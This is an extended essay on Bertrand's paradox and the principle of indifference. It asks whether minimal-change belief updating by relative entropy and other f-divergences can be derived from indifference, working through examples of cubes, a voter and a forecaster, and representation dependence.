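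Jaynes could reply that a tossed straw falls without regard to the circle, whereas the spinner and the stick start from its centre or its edge. If "at random" means that the line is placed independently of the circle, 1/2 seems right. But that independence is a fact about the procedure that we would need to be told. Drory still finds Jaynes's method useful once we know the procedure. With the straws, for example, nobody selects the midpoint directly, and the symmetries are a good way to work out where midpoints will fall.

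Jaynes admits that the method does not solve the wine and water puzzle, which leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy every requirement. Norton shows how this happens with a simpler case, in which we know only that x lies between 0 and 1.

- The quantity 1 − x also lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives x again. The two descriptions are symmetrical, so "x is at most c" must be as probable as "x is at least 1 − c", for every c.
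- The quantity 1 − √(2x − x²) lies between 0 and 1 as well, and applying the same formula to it also gives x again. So "x is at most c" must be as probable as "x is at least 1 − √(2c − c²)".

For c = 1/2, these requirements make "x is at least 0.5" and "x is at least 0.134" equally probable, which leaves no probability for the values in between. Other choices of c remove the probability from the rest of the range in the same way, so no distribution meets both requirements. The square-root formula is artificial, but to dismiss it we would have to know something about what x measures, and we were supposed to know only its range.

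Some objective Bayesians, who think that evidence alone should fix a person's probabilities, propose replacing the principle of indifference with maximum entropy. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that this does no better with the chord and runs into a new paradox of its own. (Whether minimal-change updating has the same defect is a separate matter, since it starts from a prior.)

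### Is the mistake in the principle or in the judgements of symmetry?

Roger White, in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, defends the principle by arguing that its critics blame the wrong premise. He calls two propositions evidentially symmetric for a person if she has no more reason to believe one than the other. We can use this notion to derive an absurd result about the cubes without mentioning probabilities. We can divide the possible face areas into four equal intervals, A1 to A4, starting with the smallest.

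1. The evidence is symmetric between "the side is at most 1/2" and "the side is more than 1/2".
2. The evidence is symmetric between A1 and A2.
3. "The side is at most 1/2" is the same proposition as A1, and "the side is more than 1/2" is the same as "A2, A3 or A4".
4. So the evidence is symmetric between A2 and A1, and between A1 and "A2, A3 or A4".
5. So it is symmetric between A2 and "A2, A3 or A4".

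The conclusion can't be right, because "A2, A3 or A4" is true whenever A2 is, and in other cases too. White infers that one of the judgements in steps 1 and 2 must be false, even if we can't tell which. Opponents of the principle rely on both judgements to construct the paradox, so they have a problem too. On this view the principle is fine, but we are not very good at recognising when evidence is symmetric.

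The move from step 4 to step 5 is the weak point because it assumes that evidential symmetry is transitive. It may not be, since having no more reason for either proposition than for the other also covers pairs that one can't compare. A woman may have no more reason to expect rain in Lima tomorrow than to expect that the next stranger she meets has a brother, or vice versa. She may also have no more reason to expect rain in Lima tomorrow or the day after than to expect that the stranger has a brother, or vice versa. Yet she has more reason to expect rain on at least one of the two days than to expect rain tomorrow. If the judgements about the cubes are like this, steps 1 and 2 can both be true and step 5 does not follow.

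White could insist that symmetry means equal support, which is transitive. But that reading gives the weaker principle that Keynes held. Our ignorance about the factory does not establish that the support is equal, so the principle no longer gives a probability for the side length. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails. Eva notes that other defenders try to rescue the principle by letting a person hold a set of probabilities instead of one.

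### Ignorance without a probability distribution

Norton blames the assumption that probabilities can express complete ignorance, not the principle or the judgements of symmetry. He instead proposes a single degree of support, which follows from two requirements. If we are completely ignorant about a proposition, we should support it and its negation equally, and a proposition should never have less support than another that entails it.

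"The side is at most 1/4" entails "the side is at most 1/2", so it has at most as much support. "At most 1/2" has the same support as its negation, "more than 1/2". That entails "more than 1/4", so it has at most as much support as "more than 1/4", which has the same support as its own negation, "at most 1/4". This is the proposition we began with, so all four have equal support. Norton uses a story about a code book to defend the requirement that a proposition and its negation have equal support. Someone who knows nothing about a coded message learns that the sender used another book, in which the code for "sea" means "not sea". If she was really ignorant, this should not change how strongly she believes what the message says.

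The choice between side, area and volume then makes no difference, because every open proposition about the cube has the same support on all three scales.

Norton makes a good case that no single probability distribution represents complete ignorance, but his degrees don't help with betting on cubes, just as they didn't help with betting on counters.

### Where a symmetry is given

Jaynes wants to keep some form of the principle mainly because it has worked. James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict the viscosity of gases, and poker players bet on odds that treat all arrangements of the cards as equally likely. But the poker odds hold largely because the cards are shuffled. If some hands came up too often, Jaynes says, we would conclude that nobody had shuffled the cards properly.

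Van Fraassen discusses a similar success, Buffon's needle problem. A needle falls on a floor marked with parallel lines that are two needle lengths apart. If its angle to the lines is uniform, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. If instead the distance it reaches across the floor, measured at right angles to the lines, is uniform, the probability is 1/4. Symmetry favors the uniform angle, because the problem does not depend on which way the lines run, and a uniform angle stays uniform when we turn the floor, while a uniform distance does not. Experiments agree well with 1/π. Van Fraassen accepts that symmetry can determine the answer once we have a model of the situation, but whether real needles fit the model is an empirical question.

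In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) state the principle for spaces that have their own symmetries. The principle assigns the probabilities that these symmetries leave unchanged, as sliding an interval along a line leaves its length unchanged. Gyenis and Rédei read Bertrand's paradox as a proof that relabelling the outcomes need not preserve these probabilities. This reading removes the contradiction, because the three answers belong to three different spaces, but someone given only Bertrand's question still does not know which space to use.

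More recently, Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024) also proposes limiting where indifference applies, through a more general epistemic principle, and describes this as a solution in Bertrand's spirit. Known chances can also justify equal probabilities through the Principal Principle, under which people should match their degrees of belief to the chances they know. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) maintain, against an earlier argument, that the Principal Principle does not imply the principle of indifference.

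In the example of the glass of wine and water, symmetry fixes some probabilities but not others. If we treat wine and water as interchangeable, the probability that there is no more wine than water is 1/2, whichever scale we use. But the symmetry doesn't determine how the other half of the probability is spread between equal amounts and three times as much wine as water, so the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

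## Does minimal change follow from the principle of indifference?

A voter gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 of winning an election. A forecaster she trusts tells her that A is at least as likely to win as B. Her prior doesn't fit this, so minimal-change updating changes her probabilities to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) if change is measured by inverse relative entropy, and to (0.293, 0.293, 0.414) if it is measured by relative entropy.

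Dominiak and colleagues suggest in a 2025 footnote that the principle of indifference could lead the agent to change her prior as little as possible, because she has no way "to assign likelihoods" to the distributions in the information set I. By "likelihoods" they mean the probability of each distribution in I, not the probability of the message in each state. They do not develop the idea, and none of their theorems depends on it.

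The suggestion is incomplete, because someone who moves to the nearest distribution doesn't obviously give equal probabilities to anything. To connect minimal change to indifference, we have to find something that the voter could treat as equally probable. This might be the distributions in I or long sequences of election results. She might also treat the forecaster's message as equally probable in all the states it does not distinguish.

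### Equal probability for every distribution in I

The footnote most directly suggests applying the principle to the distributions in I. If the voter can't say which of them are more probable, the principle makes them all equally probable. Her new probability for A is then the average of the probabilities these distributions give A.

We can find this average by drawing the distributions as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty that one candidate wins. The distributions that make A at least as likely as B fill half of the triangle. This half is itself a triangle, with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The average of the points in a triangle is the average of its corners, so the voter's new beliefs are (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

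Her prior played no part in this calculation. A voter who had been almost certain that B would win would end up with the same beliefs, and so would one whose prior of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) already agreed with the forecaster. Bickel (2015), in *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict*, objects to averaging for this reason. Indifference is also inconsistent with the voter's prior even before the forecast, because if she had thought all distributions over the three candidates equally probable, she would have given each candidate 1/3 rather than (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

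Weighting the distributions in I differently would not make their average the nearest point. Minimal change makes A and B equally likely. Every distribution in I makes A at least as likely as B, and almost all make A more likely, so their average can make the two equally likely only if the voter puts all her weight on distributions in which they are. The forecaster gave her no reason to do that.

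Averaging is a reasonable method in its own right. *Statistical Mechanics of Inference* (2013) takes as an axiom that all distributions that fit the constraints are equally probable, and shows that their average then has the smallest expected error. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) derives averaging from Bayes' rule by starting with equal probability for all distributions and conditioning on the information set. In one of Jaeger's examples, we learn that a biased coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Averaging gives 0.75, while the distribution nearest to a fair coin gives 0.6. Jaeger finds 0.75 more intuitive, since the range probably came from someone who tossed the coin, saw about 75% heads and added a margin of error.

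But averaging is an alternative to minimal change and can't justify it. Dominiak and colleagues build their model on an axiom called Informational Betweenness. If a vague message and a more precise one would leave a person with the same beliefs, then any message more precise than the first and less precise than the second must also leave her with those beliefs. Minimal change satisfies this axiom, because the distribution nearest the prior in a large set is still the nearest in any smaller set that contains it. Averaging violates it, because the ranges 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.8 both have an average of 0.75, but the range 0.6 to 0.8, which lies between them, has an average of 0.7.

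The average also depends on how finely the voter describes the outcomes. Suppose she divides "C wins" into a narrow win and a landslide, and again treats all distributions that fit the news as equally probable. A's probability falls from 1/2 to 3/8 and C's rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although she has learned nothing new about C. Jaeger reports the same defect for the coin, where the answer changes if we also ask whether the coin is a quarter.

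### Two to one or three to one?

Zhao connects the principle of insufficient reason with a rule that does use the prior, the "neutral rule". The forecaster compared only A and B, so the voter leaves C at 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 between A and B. According to Zhao, if all distributions in which A is at least as likely as B are equally likely, then A is on average twice as likely as B. The voter's new beliefs are therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

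The figure of two to one depends on which quantity she treats as uniform. The ratio of B's probability to A's can be anything from 0 to 1. If it is uniform, its average is 1/2, which is Zhao's result. But she could equally well consider A's share of the 0.6, which can be anything from 1/2 to 1. If the share is uniform, its average is 3/4, and A is three times as likely as B. The cube factory example has the same dependence on parametrisation.

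The neutral rule also requires a second choice, which is what quantity to average. Someone who is unsure which distribution is right gets her probability for A by averaging the probabilities of A, not the ratios. If the ratio is uniformly distributed, the average probability of A is ln 2, or about 0.693, so the odds are neither two to one nor three to one.

| Quantity taken as uniform | Quantity averaged | A | B | A's probability divided by B's |
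|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of the 0.6 | A's share | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 |
| B's probability divided by A's | The same ratio | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B's probability divided by A's | A's share | 0.416 | 0.184 | 2.26 |

She can't take the ratio of A's probability to B's as uniform, because it has no upper limit.

None of the results in the table is a minimal change. The half-way point on the straight line from her prior to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which already fits the news. It is also nearer to the prior on any measure of distance that grows along a straight line from the prior. Zhao notes that no constrained optimisation can reproduce an updating rule of this kind unless the rule moves probability only until the two events are equally likely. So the one rule Zhao derives from insufficient reason is not a form of minimal change.

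We could also object that the principle doesn't apply here, because the voter's prior seems to be a reason to find (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) more plausible than (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The principle doesn't lead to the distribution nearest the prior whether or not the prior counts as a reason. If it does count, the principle doesn't apply to the distributions in I, and otherwise the principle leads to an average that ignores the prior.

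### Equal probability for every sequence of outcomes

Another argument for minimal change applies indifference to sequences of outcomes and weights each distribution by the number of sequences that produce it. Jaynes credited it to Graham Wallis and used it to justify maximum entropy, which amounts to minimal change from a uniform prior.

Imagine throwing n balls into three boxes labelled A, B and C. The fraction of balls in each box then serves as the probability of that candidate. There are 3ⁿ ways for the n balls to fall, and *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015) invokes the principle of indifference to treat all of them as equally likely. Many of these ways lead to the same fractions. The number of ways to get n₁, n₂ and n₃ balls in the boxes is

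W = n!/(n₁! × n₂! × n₃!)

With twelve balls, of which six must be in box A, there are 18,480 ways to put three in each of boxes B and C, 5,544 ways to put five in B and one in C, and 924 ways to put all six in B. The ratio between even and uneven divisions grows with the number of balls. With 1,200 balls and 600 in A, there are about 10⁶³ times as many ways to put 300 in each of B and C as to put 500 in B and 100 in C.

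The connection with entropy comes from Stirling's approximation, ln n! ≈ n ln n − n. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the fractions of balls in the boxes, it gives

(1/n) × ln W ≈ −(f₁ ln f₁ + f₂ ln f₂ + f₃ ln f₃)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the fractions. So when we throw out the results that do not fit the information, nearly all the remaining ways lead to fractions close to those with the highest entropy.

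This is the wrong answer for the voter. If all sequences are equally probable, the most numerous fractions are 1/3 for each candidate. These already make A as likely as B, so the forecaster's message changes nothing, and counting replaces the voter's prior with the uniform distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The argument can't be used to support the principle of indifference either, although *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (2011) offers it as "intuitive and quantitative support". The paper calculates that with about 5,000 balls and two boxes, only about one in a thousand possible placements produces a distribution significantly different from half and half. But the calculation gives every placement the same weight. If each ball had a 70% chance of landing in the first box, nearly all the weight would be on placements with about 70% of the balls there. *What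 is the question that MaxEnt answers?* also expresses scepticism about Wallis's argument, describing it as an interesting limit theorem about random draws rather than a reason to maximise entropy.

### Counting with a prior that is not uniform

To bring the voter's prior back, we can let the draws have her probabilities. Each draw gives A with probability 0.2, B with 0.4 and C with 0.4, independently of the others. A sequence in which the three candidates have the fractions f₁, f₂ and f₃ then has the probability

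0.2^(n f₁) × 0.4^(n f₂) × 0.4^(n f₃)

Multiplying this by the number of such sequences gives approximately exp(−n × D(f‖μ)), where D(f‖μ) is the relative entropy of the fractions f from her prior μ. Fractions with a larger relative entropy are exponentially less probable, so if we know only that the fractions lie in I, they are almost certainly close to the member of I with the smallest relative entropy.

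This is the Gibbs conditioning principle. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states it precisely for a convex set that meets a technical condition: given that the fractions lie in the set, the probabilities for the first draw converge to the nearest distribution by relative entropy as n grows. *The concentration game* (2026) explains how this comes about. Let π* be the nearest distribution in I. Then every other distribution π in I satisfies

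D(π‖μ) ≥ D(π‖π*) + D(π*‖μ)

The further π is from π*, the larger its relative entropy from the prior, and the faster its probability falls as n grows. In 100 draws from the voter's prior, a result of 29 wins for A, 29 for B and 42 for C is about 30,000 times as probable as a result of 40, 20 and 40.

However, the number of draws matters. The table shows the average fractions in the sequences where A wins at least as often as B.

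| Number of draws | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 5/13 | 2/13 | 6/13 |
| 100 | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.416 |
| No limit | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |

With one draw, "A wins at least as often as B" means that B does not win, and the voter conditions on that event. She gets the minimal change only with very many draws. When the information is an event, such as "B will not win", she gets the Bayesian answer for any number of draws.

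Bickel uses Gibbs conditioning to revise a prior that conflicts with what experts believe. The sequence of draws is only a mathematical device, so it can be as long as one likes without requiring any data. The method also leaves a prior unchanged if that prior already fits the information, because nearly all long sequences then satisfy the condition. It therefore reproduces minimal change by relative entropy more fully than any kind of averaging over I does. This leaves the question of how much the method still relies on indifference.

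### What the independent draws assume

Gibbs conditioning needs the results of different elections to be independent, but the voter's prior describes only one election and doesn't tell us how several would be related. Suppose instead that she thinks the electorate is in one of two moods, each with a probability of 1/2. In the first mood the candidates' chances are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and in the second they are (0, 0.6, 0.4). The average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the same prior for one election as before. But if the mood lasts through a long series of elections, and she learns that A won at least as often as B, she can be nearly certain that the mood is the first one. Her new beliefs are then (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) rather than the nearest distribution.

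A voter who assumes independence is in effect certain that A will win close to 20% of a long series of elections, B close to 40% and C close to 40%. The probability that A wins at least as often as B in 100 elections is then only about 0.5%, whereas with the two moods it is about 1/2. She would have to treat the forecaster's message as a report of an extraordinary coincidence in draws from her prior, not as a sign that her prior was mistaken. The principle of indifference does not require this, and a voter who thinks the forecaster knows more than she does would conclude that her prior was mistaken.

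A related problem is that the result only applies to draws in the series. If the draws are independent, a later election still has the probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), however often A won before. A commenter on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* similarly says that someone who has observed a certain average in the past need not expect the same average for the next observation. The same problem arises for a patient who reads about a treatment, because she wasn't in the trial.

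*Generating New Beliefs From Old* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 2013) gives a way to include the case in question in the series. Suppose a birdwatcher glimpses a bird and gives a probability of 0.8 that it is red. Bacchus and colleagues imagine a set of birds that are all "just like" this one as far as she can tell, and take her belief to mean that 80% of them are red. The bird she saw belongs to the set, so what she believes about the set also applies to the bird. If she also knows that 70% of red birds and 10% of other birds are cardinals, her probability that it is a cardinal is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. They show that in their framework, this method agrees with minimising relative entropy. The method works naturally when many glimpses would look the same, but for an election that happens once, there is no real set of elections "just like" it.

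Their framework also shows how indifference could produce the prior itself. It belongs to a method called random worlds. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* explains that this method uses the principle of indifference to make every possible world equally likely. Similarly, suppose the voter can list five scenarios for the election, and A wins in one, B in two and C in two. If the scenarios are equally probable, she gets her prior of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If every sequence of scenarios is also equally probable, the draws are independent, and minimal change by relative entropy follows from counting alone.

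This is the closest that indifference comes to implying all of minimal change, but it requires two strong assumptions. She needs a list of equally probable scenarios, and she has to give every sequence of them the same probability. Her 0.2 for A probably comes from polls and past elections, not from counting scenarios. If it does come from a list, someone else can divide the scenarios differently, as the painter did with the colours. And as with the urn whose contents were unknown, a person who gives every sequence the same probability can't learn from earlier draws what to expect of later ones.

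### A similar argument for inverse relative entropy

Gibbs conditioning leads to (0.293, 0.293, 0.414), but another limit theorem leads to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the nearest distribution by inverse relative entropy. This theorem concerns someone who uses Bayes' rule but has ruled out the truth from the start. The statistician Robert Berk was the first to study where such a person ends up as data accumulate, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). If one of the distributions she considers possible has a smaller D(true‖considered) than all the others, she becomes almost certain of it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends this result to much larger families of distributions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that the result needs more assumptions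 than one might expect, but these cause no difficulty with three candidates.

Zhao applies Berk's theorem to minimal change. Let the true distribution be the voter's prior μ, and let her consider only the distributions in I. If she observes n elections in which the candidates win in the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the probability of these data under a distribution π is

π(A)^(0.2n) × π(B)^(0.4n) × π(C)^(0.4n)

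The logarithm of this is −n × D(μ‖π) plus a term that is the same for every π. The data therefore favour the distribution in I with the smallest inverse relative entropy, by a margin that grows with n.

We can watch this happen if she starts with equal probability for every distribution in I:

| Elections observed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.245 | 0.385 |
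| 100 | 0.313 | 0.289 | 0.398 |
| No limit | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

The first row is the plain average over I, and the last is the minimal change. Indifference determines her starting weights, but she moves to the nearest distribution because of the data, and would do so from almost any other starting weights.

The voter has no such data. Zhao comments that she behaves as if she thought her prior was true but was forced to reason within I, and that this matches our idea of a conservative person. This describes her well, but it does not make her reasonable. If she accepts what the forecaster told her, she should not expect election results in the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

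Berk's theorem and Gibbs conditioning give different answers because they use the prior differently. Gibbs conditioning generates the draws from the prior and uses the news to restrict the fractions, whereas Berk's theorem takes the fractions from the prior and uses the news to restrict what could have generated them. The two answers differ only slightly here, but the principle of indifference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

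### Equal likelihoods within a cell

Both limit theorems require the voter to imagine a long series of elections. She can avoid this by applying the principle of indifference to the forecaster's message. She may have no reason to think the forecaster was more likely to make this comparison in one state of the world than in another.

Suppose she divides "C wins" into a narrow win with a prior probability of 0.3 and a landslide with 0.1. The forecaster compared A with B and did not distinguish between these two ways for C to win. If the message is equally probable in both, it has some likelihood λ in each. By Bayes' rule, her new probabilities for them are 0.3λ and 0.1λ, both divided by the total probability of the message. Their ratio is

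(0.3 × λ)/(0.1 × λ) = 3

which is what it was before. The same holds for any set of states that the message does not distinguish, which we can call a cell. If the likelihood is the same throughout a cell, the odds between its states stay the same, and so all its probabilities change by the same factor.

The converse is also true. For messages that give a new probability to each cell of a partition, Grünwald and Halpern prove that Jeffrey's rule gives the correct probabilities inside a cell exactly when the message is equally likely in all the states of that cell. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) similarly states that Jeffrey's rule on a partition can turn one distribution into another exactly when the ratio of new to old probability is constant within each cell. So anyone who rescales probabilities proportionally by Jeffrey's rule is assuming equal likelihoods within each cell,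 whether or not they have likelihoods in mind.

If the patient in the treatment example treats the trial's report as equally likely whether improvement is partial or complete, she keeps the odds of 3 to 2 between them and her new beliefs are (0.2, 0.48, 0.32). This is the same minimal change as before, but she needs neither a measure of distance nor a long series of draws to derive it.

### Why a change of scale does no harm

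Assigning equal likelihoods is safer than assigning equal probabilities to the possibilities themselves, because a likelihood belongs to a single state and is not spread over a range. If a message has a likelihood of 0.3 when a cube's side is 1/2, it has the same likelihood when the cube's face area is 1/4, since these are the same cubes. A likelihood that is constant for all sides up to 1/2 is therefore constant for all areas up to 1/4 and all volumes up to 1/8. A probability density, by contrast, is multiplied by |dx/dy| when we change the variable from x to y.

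Suppose someone has a uniform prior for the side, between 0 and 1, and learns that the probability of the side being at most 1/2 is 0.8. She wants to know the new probability that the side is at most 1/4.

| Scale | Equal likelihood for all sides up to 1/2 | Probability spread evenly up to the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Area of a face | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Volume | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, she keeps her old odds and multiplies the prior probability of 0.25 by 0.8/0.5. In the right-hand column, she forgets her prior and applies the principle of indifference afresh to the small cubes, so her answer depends on the scale. Equal likelihoods ensure only that the message adds no new dependence on the scale, and they don't determine which prior she should start with.

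She doesn't even have to believe that the likelihoods are equal. If she is unsure about them, and her uncertainty about the source is independent of the state, Bayes' rule uses their expected values. If the patient thinks the report is either twice as likely after partial improvement as after complete improvement, or the other way round, and finds both equally plausible, the expected likelihoods are equal and the odds stay at 3 to 2. More generally, if swapping two states would make no difference to her opinions about the source, the expected likelihoods in these states must be equal, whatever scale she uses to describe her uncertainty. Symmetry therefore fixes everything we need inside a cell, although it fixed only some of the probabilities we wanted in the wine and water puzzle.

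### When the likelihoods are not equal

The assumption can still be wrong, because a message may favor one state over another even if it doesn't mention them separately. The patient might suspect that researchers like to report complete recoveries and talk of "improvement" only when they have few. If she thinks the report is half as likely when her own improvement would be complete as when it would be partial, her odds of partial to complete improvement go from 3:2 to 3:1, and her new beliefs are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). She has a reason to discriminate between the two states, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply and the case is no objection to it.

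The three prisoners problem is a harder case because prisoner a's answer depends on where he applies indifference. He could treat the answer "b" as equally likely whether he or c survives, which gives him a 1/2 probability of surviving. Or he could be indifferent about which name the jailer picks when both b and c are going to die, which gives him 1/3.

The second answer seems better, because it takes into account that the jailer has to say something in each state. The likelihoods of all possible messages must add up to 1 in every state, so it can be impossible for each message to be equally likely throughout its own cell. If a is certain to die, the jailer can give only one name, and if a survives he can give either of two. Grünwald and Halpern show that such conflicts are common when the possible messages overlap, as "b or a survives" and "c or a survives" do. When all the possible messages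 are about the same partition, as in a trial that would always have reported the rate of improvement and nothing else, one can construct a joint prior in which every message satisfies the condition.

Assuming equal likelihoods therefore avoids the paradoxes about scales, but some questions remain about what to be indifferent to. Someone who knows which other messages were possible should think about those first, while someone who knows nothing about them, like the voter, can at least say that she has no reason to treat a narrow win for C differently from a landslide.

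### How much probability moves between the cells

In the forecaster's comparison, the cells are "A wins", "B wins" and "C wins". Equal likelihoods within each cell fix the odds inside it but not the probabilities of the cells themselves. If the voter also applied indifference across the cells, the message would be equally likely in every state, and she would keep her prior of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which contradicts what she has learned. Her prior made B twice as likely as A, so to accept the news she must think the message is at least twice as likely when A wins as when B wins.

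Many sets of likelihoods meet this condition. The table lists some of them and the new beliefs each would lead her to by Bayes' rule, with the likelihood under "C wins" set to 1 for comparison. The last row shows what Zhao calls the radical rule, which moves all of B's probability to A.

| New beliefs | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), inverse relative entropy | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
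| (0.293, 0.293, 0.414), relative entropy | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), neutral rule | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4), radical rule | 3 | 0 | 1 |

All four are compatible with equal likelihoods inside each cell, so indifference about the message can't tell minimal change from its rivals here.

A defender might extend the idea by asking the voter to keep the likelihoods as close to equal as the news permits. This does lead to minimal change. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of new to old probability in each state is the likelihood in that state divided by the average likelihood. An f-divergence measures how far these ratios are from 1, so it also measures how uneven the likelihoods are. If she minimises it, she chooses the most even likelihoods that would make her accept the news.

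This is probably the best interpretation of the remark in the footnote, but it goes beyond the principle of indifference, because the forecaster has given the voter a reason to discriminate between A and B. How strongly she should do so depends on how much the forecaster knows. In the photograph example, the measured likelihoods took the woman from 0.4 to 0.65, well past the 0.5 at which minimal change stops. A person who wants the most even likelihoods also has to say how she measures evenness, because different measures treat C differently, as the first two rows of the table show.

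How fully indifference determines the new beliefs depends on the kind of news. When the news gives a probability for every cell, as the trial did, it is enough to accept those probabilities and treat the message as equally likely under every possibility within a given cell. When the news is a comparison, under the same assumption the voter should keep a narrow win for C three times as likely as a landslide, but she needs some other reason to stop at the point where A and B are equally likely.

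## Does minimal change depend on how the possibilities are described?

In the cube factory example, the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on whether the cubes are measured by side or by volume. Minimal-change updating might have the same fault. But updating starts from a prior, and people with different priors would be expected to end up with different beliefs anyway. A fair test is therefore to describe one prior on two scales and check whether the same evidence leads to the same beliefs.

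### One prior on two scales

Suppose a woman's prior for the side length of a cube is uniform between 0 and 1. A foreman she trusts tells her there is a 0.7 probability that the length is at most 1/2. What probability should she now assign to the length being at most 1/4?

If she works with side lengths, her prior gives probability 0.5 to sides up to 1/2 and 0.25 to sides up to 1/4. Minimizing any f-divergence gives Jeffrey's rule when the news is a new probability for one event, so she multiplies all the probabilities below 1/2 by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The probability of a side up to 1/4 becomes 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35.

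If she works in volumes, the news is about volumes up to 1/8 and the question is about volumes up to 1/64. Her prior is not flat over volume. Its density at volume v is 1/(3v^(2/3)), which is highest for small cubes. The probability of a volume of at most v is the cube root of v, which is 0.5 for v = 1/8 and 0.25 for v = 1/64. She multiplies 0.25 by 1.4 as before and gets 0.35 again.

A colleague of hers has a prior that is uniform in volume. He gives 0.125 to volumes up to 1/8 and about 0.0156 to volumes up to 1/64. When he raises the first probability to 0.7 on the foreman's news, he multiplies the second by 0.7/0.125 = 5.6 and gets 0.0875. He gets the same number if he works with side lengths.

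| Prior | Answer calculated in sides | Answer calculated in volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Uniform in volume | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |

The two people's answers differed by a factor of sixteen before the foreman spoke and by a factor of four afterward. The choice between side and volume matters only if it affects which prior someone starts with.

### Why f-divergences do not depend on the scale

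The cubes are one case of a general result. Let p(x) be the prior density of a quantity x and q(x) its new density, and let y be another quantity that always rises or always falls as x rises.

1. To go from x to y, we multiply both densities by the same factor, |dx/dy|.
2. The factor cancels in the ratio q/p, so each cube has the same ratio of new to old density on both scales.
3. The prior probability of a small interval, p(x) dx, is also the same on both scales, because the matching interval of y contains the same cubes.
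4. An f-divergence is ∫ p × f(q/p) dx, which contains only these prior probabilities and ratios. It therefore has the same value on both scales.

The information set stays the same too, since "side at most 1/2" and "volume at most 1/8" describe the same event. If the candidates and their distances from the prior are the same, the nearest candidate is also the same.

Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, call the logarithm of q/p the information density of a change in belief. They use four postulates to derive that any measure of such a change must be an average of this logarithm, but they leave open which probabilities weight the average. They also list "coordinate invariance" among the axioms that John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed for updating in 1980. Relative entropy satisfies this axiom, but so does every other f-divergence,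 so the axiom doesn't determine which one to minimise.

We have to translate the news as carefully as the prior. Suppose the foreman had said that the expected side is 1/2. The expected side under the woman's uniform prior is already 1/2, so she has nothing to change. But if she cubes the number and takes the news to mean that the expected volume is 1/8, she has to revise her beliefs, because the expected volume under her prior is 1/4. The correct translation is that the expected cube root of the volume is 1/2. This mistake is easy to make with averages, but not with statements about the probability of an event.

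A similar result holds when someone describes the possibilities in more detail. The voter with the prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) might divide "B wins" into a narrow win and a landslide, each with a probability of 0.2. The relative entropy of her new beliefs from her prior is then the sum of two parts:

- the relative entropy for the three candidates, as before;
- the relative entropy inside each candidate's cell, weighted by the new probability of the cell.

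If the news doesn't mention narrow wins or landslides, she can make the second part zero by keeping her old odds inside each cell. Only the first part remains, so she arrives at (0.293, 0.293, 0.414) with or without the extra detail. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, prove this in general for finite lists: if two priors agree about all the events that both descriptions cover, the nearest distributions by relative entropy also agree about those events. Averaging over the information set did not have this property.

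### Two measures that do depend on it

The squared distance between densities p and q is ∫ (q − p)² dx. Changing the variable from x to y multiplies the squared difference by |dx/dy|² and the width of the interval by |dy/dx|, so one factor of |dx/dy| remains. On the volume scale, this factor is largest for small cubes, so changes to their probabilities count for more than on the side scale.

The woman would notice this if she minimised squared distance. To accept the foreman's news, she has to move an extra 0.2 of probability to sides up to 1/2, and this method spreads it evenly over whatever scale she uses. On the side scale, half of the 0.2 goes to sides up to 1/4. On the area scale a quarter of it does, and on the volume scale an eighth. Her answers are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.275, all from one prior and one piece of news. (The first agrees with Jeffrey's rule only because her prior is flat on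 that scale, where adding the same amount everywhere is the same as multiplying by the same factor.)

The result of minimizing squared distance also depends on how the possibilities are listed. The voter ends up with (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) if she treats B's win as one possibility, but with (0.291, 0.291, 0.418) if she divides it into a narrow win and a landslide with probabilities of 0.2 each.

The entropy of a density, −∫ p ln p dx, depends on the scale used for x because it takes the logarithm of the density itself, not of a ratio of two densities.

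| Distribution | Entropy measured in sides | Entropy measured in volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 0 | −0.90 |
| Uniform in volume | −0.43 | 0 |

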